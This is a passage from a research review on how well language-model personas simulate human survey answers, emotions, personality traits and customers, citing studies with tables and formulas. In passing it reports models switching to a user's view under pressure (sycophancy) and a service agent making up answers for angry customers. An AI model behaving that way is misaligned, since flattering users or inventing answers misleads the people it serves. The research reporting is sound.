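In the same data, the groups' average answers have become more alike, yet group membership has become more than thirty times as important in predicting an answer, because answers vary less within each group. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites evidence of this loss of variety from a 2024 study, in which simulated people with identical profiles varied much less than real people did. That would explain why Pew Research Center, summarising earlier research, lists both stereotyped groups and too little disagreement among the faults of AI estimates.

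This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that the gaps themselves were too large. Their prompts gave a model little besides group labels, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models react to every demographic field they receive, even where human data show no such effect. Eight earlier answers give a model other evidence, which may weaken the labels' influence. But Pew's twins also had earlier answers, and they still exaggerated the differences.

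How researchers collect the answers can also affect the size of the gap between simulated groups. Wang, Shan and Ku used the probability that a model assigned to each possible answer. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for Republicans and 45% for Democrats, the gap is 10 points. If every simulated person instead gives the likelier answer, all the Republicans say "yes" and all the Democrats say "no", so the gap is 100 points.

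The models in their study still relied heavily on labels. To test this, they shuffled the demographic records among respondents, so that Joan's eight answers might appear in a prompt with the record of a young Democrat from Boston. More of the differences between groups appeared when they defined the groups by these borrowed records than when they used the respondents' real ones. A simulation can therefore reproduce a known gap between Democrats and Republicans largely by following the party label. Reproducing such a gap is a common check, but it is weak evidence that the simulation represents the people behind the labels.

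The direction of the error also depends on the subject. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three models against ten American and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models compressed group differences on some topics, exaggerated them on others, and rarely matched the surveys on which groups differ most. A researcher therefore can't correct these simulations by multiplying every gap by a fixed number. The models tended to erase differences in experiences such as access to services. Their estimates for particular groups were less accurate than assigning the overall survey average to every group, and their errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

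### How many people could twins replace?

Another option is to question some real people and use their answers to correct the twins' predictions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) defines twins' "statistical substitutability" as the extent to which their predictions reduce the human data needed for a valid conclusion about a particular quantity. A twin's usefulness may therefore vary with the quantity being estimated.

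Suppose a researcher wants to know average trust in Congress and has answers from 100 people, twins of those 100, and twins of 10,000 others. The 10,000 twins average 4.0. The 100 people average 2.8 and their own twins average 3.8, so the twins are one point too high, and the corrected estimate is 3.0. The general formula is:

estimate = λ × (average of the additional twins) + average of (person − λ × own twin)

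The weight λ lies between 0, which ignores the twins, and 1, which uses them fully. The correction removes the average bias even if the twins are very inaccurate. It makes the estimate more precise only if the twins also predict which people answer above or below the average. With an unlimited supply of twins, the variance falls by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance by at most 4%. The twins can replace a tenth of the human sample only if the correlation exceeds √0.1, or about 0.32.

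Wang, Hunt and colleagues calculated this correlation for 12 classic experiments in Twin-2K-500, separately from the effect of the experimental condition. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26, so the twins could not make up for even a missing tenth of the participants in any of the experiments. In one experiment on how wording frames a choice, the effect among twins was fairly close to the effect among people (0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76), but the correlation was only 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who would respond unusually.

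Party differences should be easier to simulate, because a persona can state the party. The researchers used a 2020 study in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side overestimated the other's hostility by 24 to 38 points on four measures. Six models then answered as 1,387 partisans from Twin-2K-500, with three kinds of persona: the party alone, nine facts including the party, and a free-text summary of the person's wider profile. The table shows the average error in points over the four measures.

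| Model | Party only | Nine facts | Free-text summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.7 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.8 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1 | 75.5 | 74.9 |

The free-text summary gave a lower error than the nine facts in three models and a higher error in the other three. The largest change was in Qwen3.8-27B, whose error rose by almost nine points. People overestimate by about 30 points on average, so a simulation in which neither party misjudged the other would have an error of about 30. Half of the models had a larger error than that with every persona. The twins and the human reference come from different samples, so some of the error may reflect real differences between the people in them.

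A richer persona can improve predictions of individuals without improving comparisons between groups. Suppose that, with a short persona, half the twins in each party answer two points too high and half answer two points too low. The errors cancel, so the gap between the party averages is correct. If a longer persona makes every Republican twin answer one point too high and every Democratic twin one point too low, each twin's error is halved, but the gap is wrong by two points.

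Human answers corrected the group comparisons much more than any change of persona did. With answers from 115 people, the error of GPT-5.4 with nine facts fell from 26.5 to 7.2 points. But when the weight λ also had to be estimated from such a small sample, including the twins often made the result less precise than using the human answers alone.

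## Emotional state written into the prompt

The personas compared so far mostly describe who people are and leave out how they feel when answering. To add a mood, a prompt can name the emotion ("Joan is angry"), describe a scene that would evoke it ("A truck has just cut across the front of Joan's bus, and the driver laughed at her"), or give a history that explains it (Joan has reported this junction to the council four times and nobody has replied). A label leaves the model to fill in what angry people do. A scene gives the anger a cause, and a history can also give it a target, so that Joan is curt with a council official but gentle with a frightened child.

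Researchers often place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how calm or worked up the person is). Sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal. Anger and anxiety are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so these scales separate them poorly.

### A card game after an imagined scene

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested whether an emotional scene changes a model's later decisions. They asked a model to write about 100 words describing an imagined event that would make it, for example, very angry. The description could not name the emotion. In one scene, after months of hard work, a friend loses a job to someone who had contributed nothing. The researchers put the scene into the prompt as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and then explained the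 rules of an unrelated game.

The researchers first checked that the scenes conveyed the right emotions. Six models rated the scenes for valence and arousal, and the ratings fell in roughly the right regions, although anger and anxiety had higher arousal than in human data. Four of the models separated anger from sadness, and the researchers used those four in the game. Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion 95% of the time. But the researchers told the models to rate the emotion expressed in the text, not their own, so the ratings are not evidence that a model then acted as an angry person would.

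The game was the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists devised to study poor decisions after damage to part of the frontal lobe. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks:

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Result in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | Loss |
| B | $100 | Rare, larger | Loss |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | Profit |
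| D | $50 | Rare, larger | Profit |

Players don't know this and have to learn it from the results. Suppose ten cards from deck A bring $1,000 in gains and $1,250 in penalties. The player then loses $250, even though every card seems to pay well. The net score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B. A player who draws 13 good cards and 7 bad ones in a block of 20 scores 6, and replacing one bad card with a good one raises the score by 2.

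Ho and colleagues built three kinds of agent around each model. The Query agent received a list of all past results before every choice. The ReAct agent wrote out brief reasoning before choosing, and the Reflexion agent kept a short note on strategy, which it revised as it played. With no emotion in the prompt, the Reflexion agent's learning curve was the closest to the human one. The researchers ran each configuration 18 times, with the same payoffs and deck orders in the emotional and neutral conditions.

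In the human study that Ho and colleagues followed, happy people's gains rose sharply early in the game, while sad people's rose more gradually. The agents showed no reliable shift of this kind. The most detailed tests compared anger with no emotion on four outcomes for each of 12 combinations of model and agent. Only two of the 48 differences were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance at the 5% level (48 × 0.05 = 2.4).

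A small effect is still possible. Over the first 40 rounds, anger lowered the net score in nine of the 12 combinations, and the average change across all 12 was about −2 points, or one fewer good choice in 40. With the Reflexion agent, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about three or four choices or more in a block of 20. The human study tested happiness and sadness, so it gives no benchmark for anger.

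Ho and colleagues found no average effect, so they looked for effects of anger under particular conditions. When the Reflexion agent with GPT-oss-20b chose mostly bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it recovered less in the next 20 if its prompt contained an anger scene. With Qwen2.5-7B, anger made the Query agent settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, but with GPT-oss-20b it made the same agent settle later. These findings come from a search through many combinations, so it is better to treat them as leads for new experiments. All four models were small, with roughly 4 to 20 billion weights, and the leading models of late 2026 may respond differently.

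### What happens when the prompt names the emotion

Naming an emotion can have a much larger effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests on Qwen3-4B, another small model, and used prompts that told it which emotion to simulate. One task offered a choice between a sure payment and a gamble, such as $5 or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average (0.1 × $100), so a player who only maximises expected earnings would take it.

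The model nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value when the prompt contained no emotion, but it almost never gambled when the prompt contained fear, whatever the payoff. Fear makes people more cautious too, but psychological theory predicts that they will still respond to a larger payoff.

Tak and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how the model used the instruction. Its written reasoning was calm in tone and treated the emotion as a premise, along the lines of "because I feel fear, I should avoid risk". This fits the view that a persona is an impression performed by the Assistant, which follows an instruction to seem afraid by doing the most obviously fearful thing.

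The researchers also tried adding a pattern of numbers associated with fear directly to the model's hidden states, with no emotion in the prompt. The effects were smaller and less reliable, but the model still gambled more when the payoff improved. So the model could act fearful in a more moderate way than it did when prompted. Milder wording in the prompt did not reliably moderate the effect.

The prompts did not always shift the model's choices the way emotions shift people's. Published studies find that sadness makes people less wary of gambles with unknown odds, but it made the model slightly more wary. People also usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it. The model named lower selling prices than buying prices even without an emotion, and neither method corrected this under any emotion. Adding a mood to a persona doesn't help much if the model's behaviour without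 a mood is already unlike a person's.

Relevance may explain the contrast with the card game. An instruction to be afraid implies that fear should affect the answer, whereas a story about a friend's job has no obvious bearing on a deck of cards. Tak and colleagues point out that people tend to show the opposite pattern, with moods influencing them more when they don't notice the source. The relevance explanation needs a direct test because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different emotions.

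Emotion can also be written into the case a model judges, which is different from giving the model itself a mood. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion to descriptions of moral situations. Positive emotions made models judge the conduct more acceptable, and negative emotions made them judge it less acceptable, sometimes enough to reverse a yes-or-no verdict.

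### Anger at an unfair split

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, let the task provoke an emotion instead of writing a current one into the prompt, and compared the agents' results with those of people playing the same game. They recruited 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and built an agent to match each adult in each of four models, making 4,068 agents.

In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or in their own favour, with splits from 16–14 to 20–10. The participant watched and had 10 points. They could accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. People and agents rated their valence and arousal after seeing the split and again after deciding.

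The personas gave each participant's age, gender and location, along with questionnaire scores for traits such as emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. These scores described how easily the participant gets upset, while any reason to be upset came from the game. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment without personas to see what this information contributed.

| | Punished, no persona | Punished, with persona | Weight of emotion, no persona | Weight of emotion, with persona | Pattern match, no persona | Pattern match, with persona |
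|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75% | 68% | 41% | 65% | 0.003 | 0.745 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 79% | 51% | 63% | 0.043 | 0.645 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 82% | 48% | 52% | −0.006 | 0.513 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 86% | 13% | 18% | −0.041 | 0.176 |
| People | – | 35% | – | 35% | – | – |

The pattern match is the main evidence that personas made the agents' emotions and choices more human-like. To calculate it, the researchers correlated responses between every pair of situations, using both emotions and choices, and then correlated the human results with the agents'. One such correlation shows whether people who punish a 16–14 split also tend to punish an 18–12 split. For o3-mini, personas raised the match from almost zero to 0.745.

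That gain is less impressive than it looks because, without personas, all 1,017 agents of a given model received the same description of the game. The differences between them were therefore largely random and unlikely to follow a human pattern. Personas made the agents differ more consistently, in ways that resembled the differences among people. But the match would stay the same if the researchers shuffled which agent was paired with which participant, so it doesn't measure how closely each agent resembles its own participant.

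The simpler measures improved much less. People punished in 35% of rounds. Personas reduced o3-mini's rate from 75% to 68%, closing about a sixth of the gap, and changed the other models' rates by no more than four percentage points. Five of the six possible splits were unfair, so an agent that punished every unfair split at any price would punish in 83% of rounds. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 punished at exactly this rate without personas.

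Liu and colleagues found something close to such a rule. The models' punishment rates jumped when the split went from equal to 16–14 and then stayed high, whereas people punished more as the split became more unequal. People also punished less as the price of punishing rose. Most models responded to price more weakly, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was expensive. *FairMindSim* (2024) had reported a similar contrast in another fairness task, in which GPT-4o showed a stronger sense of justice and people showed a wider range of emotions.

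Personas also made most of the models rely too heavily on emotion. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each choice from the unfairness of the split, the price and the two emotion ratings, then calculated each factor's contribution. Emotion accounted for 35% of the total in people, compared with 41% in o3-mini without personas and 65% with them. Personas also moved both DeepSeek models further from the human figure. These percentages are approximate, because unfair splits also cause negative emotions and a classifier can't fully separate the two.

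The emotions were also too strong. On a valence scale from −100 to 100, people averaged −1 after seeing a split, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged −32 without a persona and −40 with one.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether reporting an emotion affects the decision. Both people and models punished more when they had to rate their feelings. People did not punish more after an equivalent arithmetic task, so entering numbers did not cause the increase. The researchers conclude that emotion helps cause punishment in models as it does in people.

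There is a simpler explanation for the models. Each agent wrote its first emotion ratings and then its choice on the same line, so any strongly negative rating was already in the text when the model computed the probability of punishing, and punishment is the consistent way to continue. This could also help explain why valence and punishment were much more closely linked in o3-mini than in people, with correlations of −0.73 and −0.19 after adjusting for price. The experiment shows that the written rating matters, but not whether anything like an emotion underlies it.

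### Angry customers

Developers also give moods to simulated customers to test customer-service agents. In *ECom-Bench*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used the model Qwen-Max to play customers of an online shop and GPT-4o to serve them. They varied whether the customer was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague, on 20 tasks they had chosen because personas affected them. The table gives the share of attempts in which the service agent solved the problem.

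| Customer | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and clear | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Impatient and clear | 48.1% | 46.6% |
| Patient and vague | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Impatient and vague | 45.0% | 40.0% |

The agent did worst with customers who were angry, impatient and vague. Anger lowered success the least, by about 2.5 points on average, compared with 6 for impatience and 8 for vagueness. With only 20 tasks, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues report that angry customers could lead the agent to make up answers instead of looking them up, while impatient ones left before giving it the information it needed.

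These results are useful for finding weaknesses in the agent, but they don't show that the simulated customers were realistic. Almost any large change in a customer's messages could affect the agent, even an unrealistic one. For example, a customer who wrote only in rhyme might also lower its success rate. The angry messages the model writes may be similarly unrealistic, because they may be much ruder or much more articulate than those of real angry customers.

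A test of realism would check whether the simulated customers and real angry customers with the same problems gave the same information, gave up at the same point and caused the same failures. Wang and colleagues derived their personas from real customer dialogues but did not make this comparison, and they acknowledge that the simulated users may not capture how real conversations develop. A label also makes the simulated customer angry from the first message, whereas a real customer may become frustrated only after several useless replies.

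### Matching emotions in dialogue

A model may not express the emotion that its prompt assigns. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models short personas with one of 25 moods, such as very unpleasant and very excited, and used a separate program to estimate the valence and arousal of the replies. The highest correlation between assigned and estimated values was 0.78 for valence (Mistral) and 0.58 for arousal (Llama 3.2). The replies were generally more pleasant and calmer than the assigned moods.

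The moods also faded when two personas talked to each other. In ten conversations between a very happy character and a very unhappy one, both played by Llama 3, the gap in valence fell from 2.0 to 0.2 on a five-step scale over 20 rounds. With Mistral it fell only from 1.9 to 1.4. Fazzi and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison, and two people in opposite moods might also grow more alike as they talk.

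In *EmoCharacter*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared models with human-written dialogue from the television comedy *Friends*. They gave a model the preceding lines of a scene, each labelled with its emotion, and asked for the character's next line and the emotion behind it. They then scored that emotion from 0 to 1 against the one human annotators had assigned to the real line. Similar emotions receive partial credit, so surprise counts as closer to joy than to sadness.

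Telling the model which character it was playing made the match worse for all seven models. GPT-4o scored 0.484 with only the preceding dialogue and about 0.42 with either of two standard role-play prompts. With GPT-3.5, one of the role-play prompts made the wording slightly more similar to the script but the emotions less similar, so a model can imitate how a character speaks without reacting as the character does.

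Feng and colleagues found that the role-playing models rarely used negative emotions. They suggest that post-training may favour pleasant replies, or that the models follow character descriptions too closely, since these often stress good qualities. The result also suggests that recent events can predict someone's next emotion better than a description of their character. For example, a conversation in which Joey has just lost a part in a play is a better clue that he will be sad than a description of him as charming.

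Adding three exchanges from the scripts to one role-play prompt raised GPT-3.5's score slightly, from 0.410 to 0.445. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on part of the *Friends* dialogue raised its score more, from 0.408 to as much as 0.499, which was higher than GPT-4o's. But the fine-tuned model made the six main characters too similar in how their emotions changed. It was also tested on the series it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that it would do better with other people.

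These scores measure how well a model matches one script, and another reply with a different emotion might have been just as believable. A fairer standard would be how often a second writer, given the same scene, chooses the same emotion as the first. Comedy writers also choose emotions for their effect on an audience, so even a perfect match would not show that the model reacts as people do in ordinary life.

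## Personality profiles: what agents say and what they do

Personality profiles describe lasting traits, which researchers usually take from the Big Five: openness (curiosity about new ideas), conscientiousness (being organised and persistent), extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism (being prone to worry). Each trait is a scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle. In questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory, people rate how far they agree with short statements about themselves, and researchers combine the answers into a score for each trait.

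The simplest trait prompt lists a few adjectives, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Other prompts describe a person's habits and motives or give scores. Agents in the interview study predicted Big Five scores, whereas here the scores define the persona. Researchers want to know whether an agent that describes itself as agreeable also acts that way.

### Detecting the persona from answers and from actions

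Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this on 12 post-trained models, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They gave the models either an agreeable persona or a self-regulated one ("disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented"). Self-regulation, which means controlling impulses in pursuit of a goal, is not one of the Big Five traits, so the models completed a separate questionnaire on it as well as the Big Five Inventory.

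Each persona had its own behavioural task. The task for self-regulation was the Columbia Card Task, in which 32 cards lie face down. Turning over a good card earns points, but turning over a bad one loses points and ends the game. The prompt gave the number of cards of each kind, and the model replied with how many it would turn over. People with better self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

The researchers tested agreeableness by measuring sycophancy, since agreeable people should switch to another person's side more often. A model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Its score was the share of dilemmas on which it switched to the user's side.

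Han and colleagues phrased each persona in three ways taken from earlier research: "You are a character who is …", "respond in a way that matches this description" and "Adopt the identity of …". For each phrasing, they used logistic regression to work out whether a model had been given the persona or a default prompt:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + β × score + controls

Here *p* is the probability that the persona was in the prompt, and the score is a questionnaire result or a measure of behaviour, in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e^β. If β is zero, the odds do not depend on the score.

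| Persona | Score used to detect it | β across the three phrasings | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The questionnaires revealed both personas reliably. Risk-taking never did, and sycophancy gave at best a weak signal that depended on the phrasing.

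The questionnaire result is unsurprising. When the prompt describes a model as "disciplined", asking the model whether it is disciplined is close to asking it to repeat the prompt. Conscientiousness scores distinguished the self-regulated persona even more clearly than self-regulation scores did (β of 4.2 to 4.8), probably because the conscientiousness questions are more similar to the adjectives in the prompt.

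These adjectives did not shift the models' choices in a consistent direction, but they may still have affected individual models. The regression pooled all 12 models, so if a persona made some bolder and others more cautious, the effects would cancel out.

### Were the tasks fair?

Traits predict single acts poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, acknowledges that correlations between Big Five traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20. At 0.20, people two standard deviations above average in agreeableness would be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in sycophancy. A persona that worked exactly like the human trait would then produce a β of roughly 0.4 for behaviour, so it would be harder to detect from behaviour than from a questionnaire. The highest sycophancy coefficient, 0.32,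 is not far below this, but the lowest is about zero, and the risk-taking coefficient should have been clearly negative.

Traits predict average behaviour over many situations much better than they predict a single act. For example, if a trait correlates at 0.2 with each of 20 different acts, and any two of the acts correlate at 0.1, the trait correlates at about 0.53 with their average. Running one card game many times reduces random error, but it still tests only one kind of situation.

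Another problem with the card game is that it has a correct answer, because the prompt told the model to maximise its points. If 31 cards earn 10 points each and one loses 100, turning over 21 or 22 cards gives the highest average score. A disciplined player might work this out and turn over more cards than a careless one who stops at ten. Similarly, a compassionate character might stick to an answer the user disagrees with, out of concern for the people in the dilemma.

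Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The study tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, while Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing.

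This success depended partly on the model's earlier answers still being in its prompt. In separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. With 30 varied character descriptions as personas, the models' self-reports usually became more consistent between conversations. However, nine models' self-reports had failed to predict their behaviour across conversations, and adding personas did not fix this for any of them.

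Even if the Big Five traits don't suit language models, replacing them doesn't by itself close the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested five traits derived from how models behave. People and other models rated 2,500 samples of behaviour, and the ratings matched the self-reports only for verbosity.

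### Personas that did change behaviour

In other studies, trait prompts clearly affected what agents did. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) varied the strength of a trait in the dictator game, where a player decides how much money to share. Agents with stronger honesty-humility, a trait from a six-trait alternative to the Big Five, shared more. Agreeableness had a weaker effect and emotionality had none, the same order as in human studies. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) found that more extraverted agents moved around more in a simulated social game (correlation 0.58). But neurotic agents switched strategy slightly less often than others, whereas neurotic people tend to switch more.

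*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with 764 people in a foraging game. Players chose among nine numbered locations, and higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards but a greater danger of attack by a predator. The agents all used Llama-3.3-70B, and their personas described an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it.

| Player | Average location | Standard deviation |
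|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 1.36 |
| Agents without a persona | 4.26 | 0.70 |
| Risk-averse agents | 3.11 | 0.88 |
| Neutral agents | 4.45 | 0.52 |
| Risk-seeking agents | 7.18 | 0.60 |

The personas worked, and they added variety that the model lacked without them. However, the agents within each group were still more alike than people in general, and the spread across groups came partly from the researchers' choice of three well-separated personas.

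The personas also contained nothing about how to treat a partner. When the game continued in pairs, both people and agents moved towards their partners' preferences. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no reliable sign of doing so. Describing an attitude to risk in a persona may be enough to change how far an agent ventures without making it react to others as a person would.

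These personas described the measured behaviour more closely than the word "disciplined" describes a number of cards. This difference may explain much of the contrast with *The Personality Illusion*. A study of wording tests the idea more directly.

### The story around the task

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same rules but different stories: a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault in a company and a diamond theft in a mansion. In each, an agent worked through four stages by reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between places. The researchers ran 1,890 sessions using three models and ten personas, such as a careful reader or someone who learns by talking.

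They then calculated how much of the variation in each kind of action came from the story and how much from the persona. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much as the persona. The models read most in the computer story, talked most in the medical one and tested most in the mystery. With GPT-4o, talking made up 29% of actions in the medical story and 6% in the computer story. The medical story had seven characters to talk to and the computer story had five, which is too small a difference to explain the gap in talking.

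Wang and colleagues attribute these habits to associations in the training data, such as the one between medicine and consultation. The habits were often unhelpful. In two of the three models, agents that talked more in the medical story solved fewer cases.

The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose, so it isn't a general measure of how weak personas are. Within a single story, changing the persona could make a large difference, sometimes between solving every case and solving none. But this effect carried over poorly to other stories. A classifier trained to recognise the personas in one game identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

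No people played these games, so the study can't show that the models were unusually sensitive to the story. A real bus driver like Joan might also ask more questions about an illness than about a broken server. If situations affect people more than traits do, a realistic agent should also change with the situation, in the ways people do.

Persona effects carried over better from one game to another when the wording named an action. One persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and talking was one of the available actions. The researchers rewrote it as someone who "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". They measured consistency by correlating the persona's distinctive behaviour in each pair of games and averaging the three correlations. The rewrite lowered this average from 0.22 to 0.01.

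That percentage overstates the evidence, because the original persona was consistent across only one pair of games, the computer fault and the theft, where the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.22. The new wording is also obscure, so the jargon, rather than the missing action words, may have caused the drop. But a second persona, which tries to examine every source once, lost 57% of its consistency when the researchers made its wording abstract, so the effect was not limited to one description.

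When the researchers told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, that type became more common in eight of nine combinations, but its frequency still depended on the story.

Bai, Zhang and Wang (*Consistent but Biased*, 2026) compared personas written as rules with personas written as traits, keeping the story fixed. They simulated a hospital department discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and varied the persona of the surgeon chairing the discussion and what the deputy was told about that surgeon. One version gave rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly. The other described only traits and motives, such as fear of complaints, and didn't mention treatment, tests or the patient's family. The table shows how often the chair chose immediate surgery.

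| Chair | Rules of conduct | Traits only |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 93% | 78% |
| No persona | 57% | 57% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

Traits alone therefore produced more than half the effect of explicit rules. These descriptions used several sentences to explain how the person makes decisions, which gave the model more information than three adjectives. But they did not make the autocratic chair ignore warning signs or drop backup plans, or make the avoidant chair pass the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress such behaviour. If so, trait prompts would reproduce people's acceptable habits better than their failings.

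### Inferring thoughts and feelings before acting

If a trait has different effects in different situations, a model might do better by working out what the situation means to the character before it acts. The method by Deng and colleagues does this in three separate calls to the same model:

1. The model reads the person's profile without seeing the task. It scores five traits from 0 to 1, including sensitivity to fairness and aversion to uncertainty, and writes rules such as "betrayal risk reduces cooperation".
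2. It reads these traits and the task, but not the original profile. It then scores the character's present state, including trust, inner conflict and fear of exploitation, and lists reasons for and against cooperating.
3. It reads only the state and the task, and decides.

In one example, a simulated student plays the prisoner's dilemma. Her trust is 0.3 when she doesn't know the other player's choice, 0.9 when she knows they cooperated and 0.1 when she knows they competed. She competes only in the last case. Her state changes with what she learns, unlike a mood written into the prompt.

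Deng and colleagues compared the results with published averages from two sets of experiments. Shafir and Tversky's, from 1992, examined choices under uncertainty, including whether people would pay to learn an opponent's move. Prentice and Miller's, from 1993, asked students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Most of the score came from comparing each simulated figure with the human one:

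score = 1 − |simulated − human| ÷ range of possible values

For example, if 40% of people cooperate and 70% of agents do, the score is 0.70. The table gives the average score for the two sets of experiments. The "Persona with reasoning" column shows the score for the better of the two ordinary personas when the model wrote free-form reasoning before answering.

| Model | No persona | Demographics | Life story | Persona with reasoning | Three-step method |
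|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.846 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.770 | 0.869 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.821 |

The three-step method did best with every model, beating plain demographics by 0.08 to 0.15 and the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.10. Free-form reasoning helped less, so extra reasoning alone can't explain the gain. The step that infers the character's state mattered more than the step that compiles the traits. Removing the state step reduced performance by 0.036 to 0.055, while removing the trait step reduced it by 0.021 to 0.033.

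The gain may have little to do with differences between individuals. Five of the paper's example participants have identical scores for fairness (0.7), sensitivity to norms (0.8) and reciprocity (0.6). The method could match the human averages by giving everyone nearly the same sensible personality. The test would not reveal this, because the human data are published averages. The experiments are also decades old and well known, so the models may have learned the results in training.

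The written state may guide the decision simply because it is already in the prompt. Stated intentions may have had the same effect within one conversation. Deng and colleagues don't claim that the scores measure anyone's psychology. Testing whether agents match individual people would require comparing the scores with what real participants thought and felt before they chose.

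## Simulated customers compared with 451 people

Developers usually test a customer-service agent with another language model playing the customer, called a user simulator, because recruiting people for every test would be slow and expensive. The simulator's persona often describes what the customer wants more than who the customer is. If the simulated customer is easier to serve than a real one, the agent will look better than it is.

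*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. The simulator receives a customer's instructions, while the agent receives the policies of an invented shop or airline and tools for searching and changing its database. In one task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more, but wants to hear both amounts. Her instructions also include her mood ("in debt and sad today").

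When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only result that the instructions and policies allow. The agent passes if it recorded the return of the bottle, changed nothing else, and told Mei both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

Because the check is automatic, researchers can put a person in the simulator's place and leave everything else unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this for all 165 tasks, 115 in the shop and 50 at the airline, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They recruited 451 American adults on Prolific in three separate groups, each of which covered every task once. The participants read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent run by GPT-5.2 and then rated it. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

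### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues compared the customers' messages on four dimensions, mostly by counting words and patterns:

- Communication style covers features such as length, politeness and how much the length varies.
- Information pattern covers how much the customer says in the first two messages, and how many order numbers, email addresses and other identifiers they give.
- Clarification covers questions, objections and expressions of doubt or certainty.
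- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

For each feature, they calculated a Dice score:

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (simulated rate + human rate)

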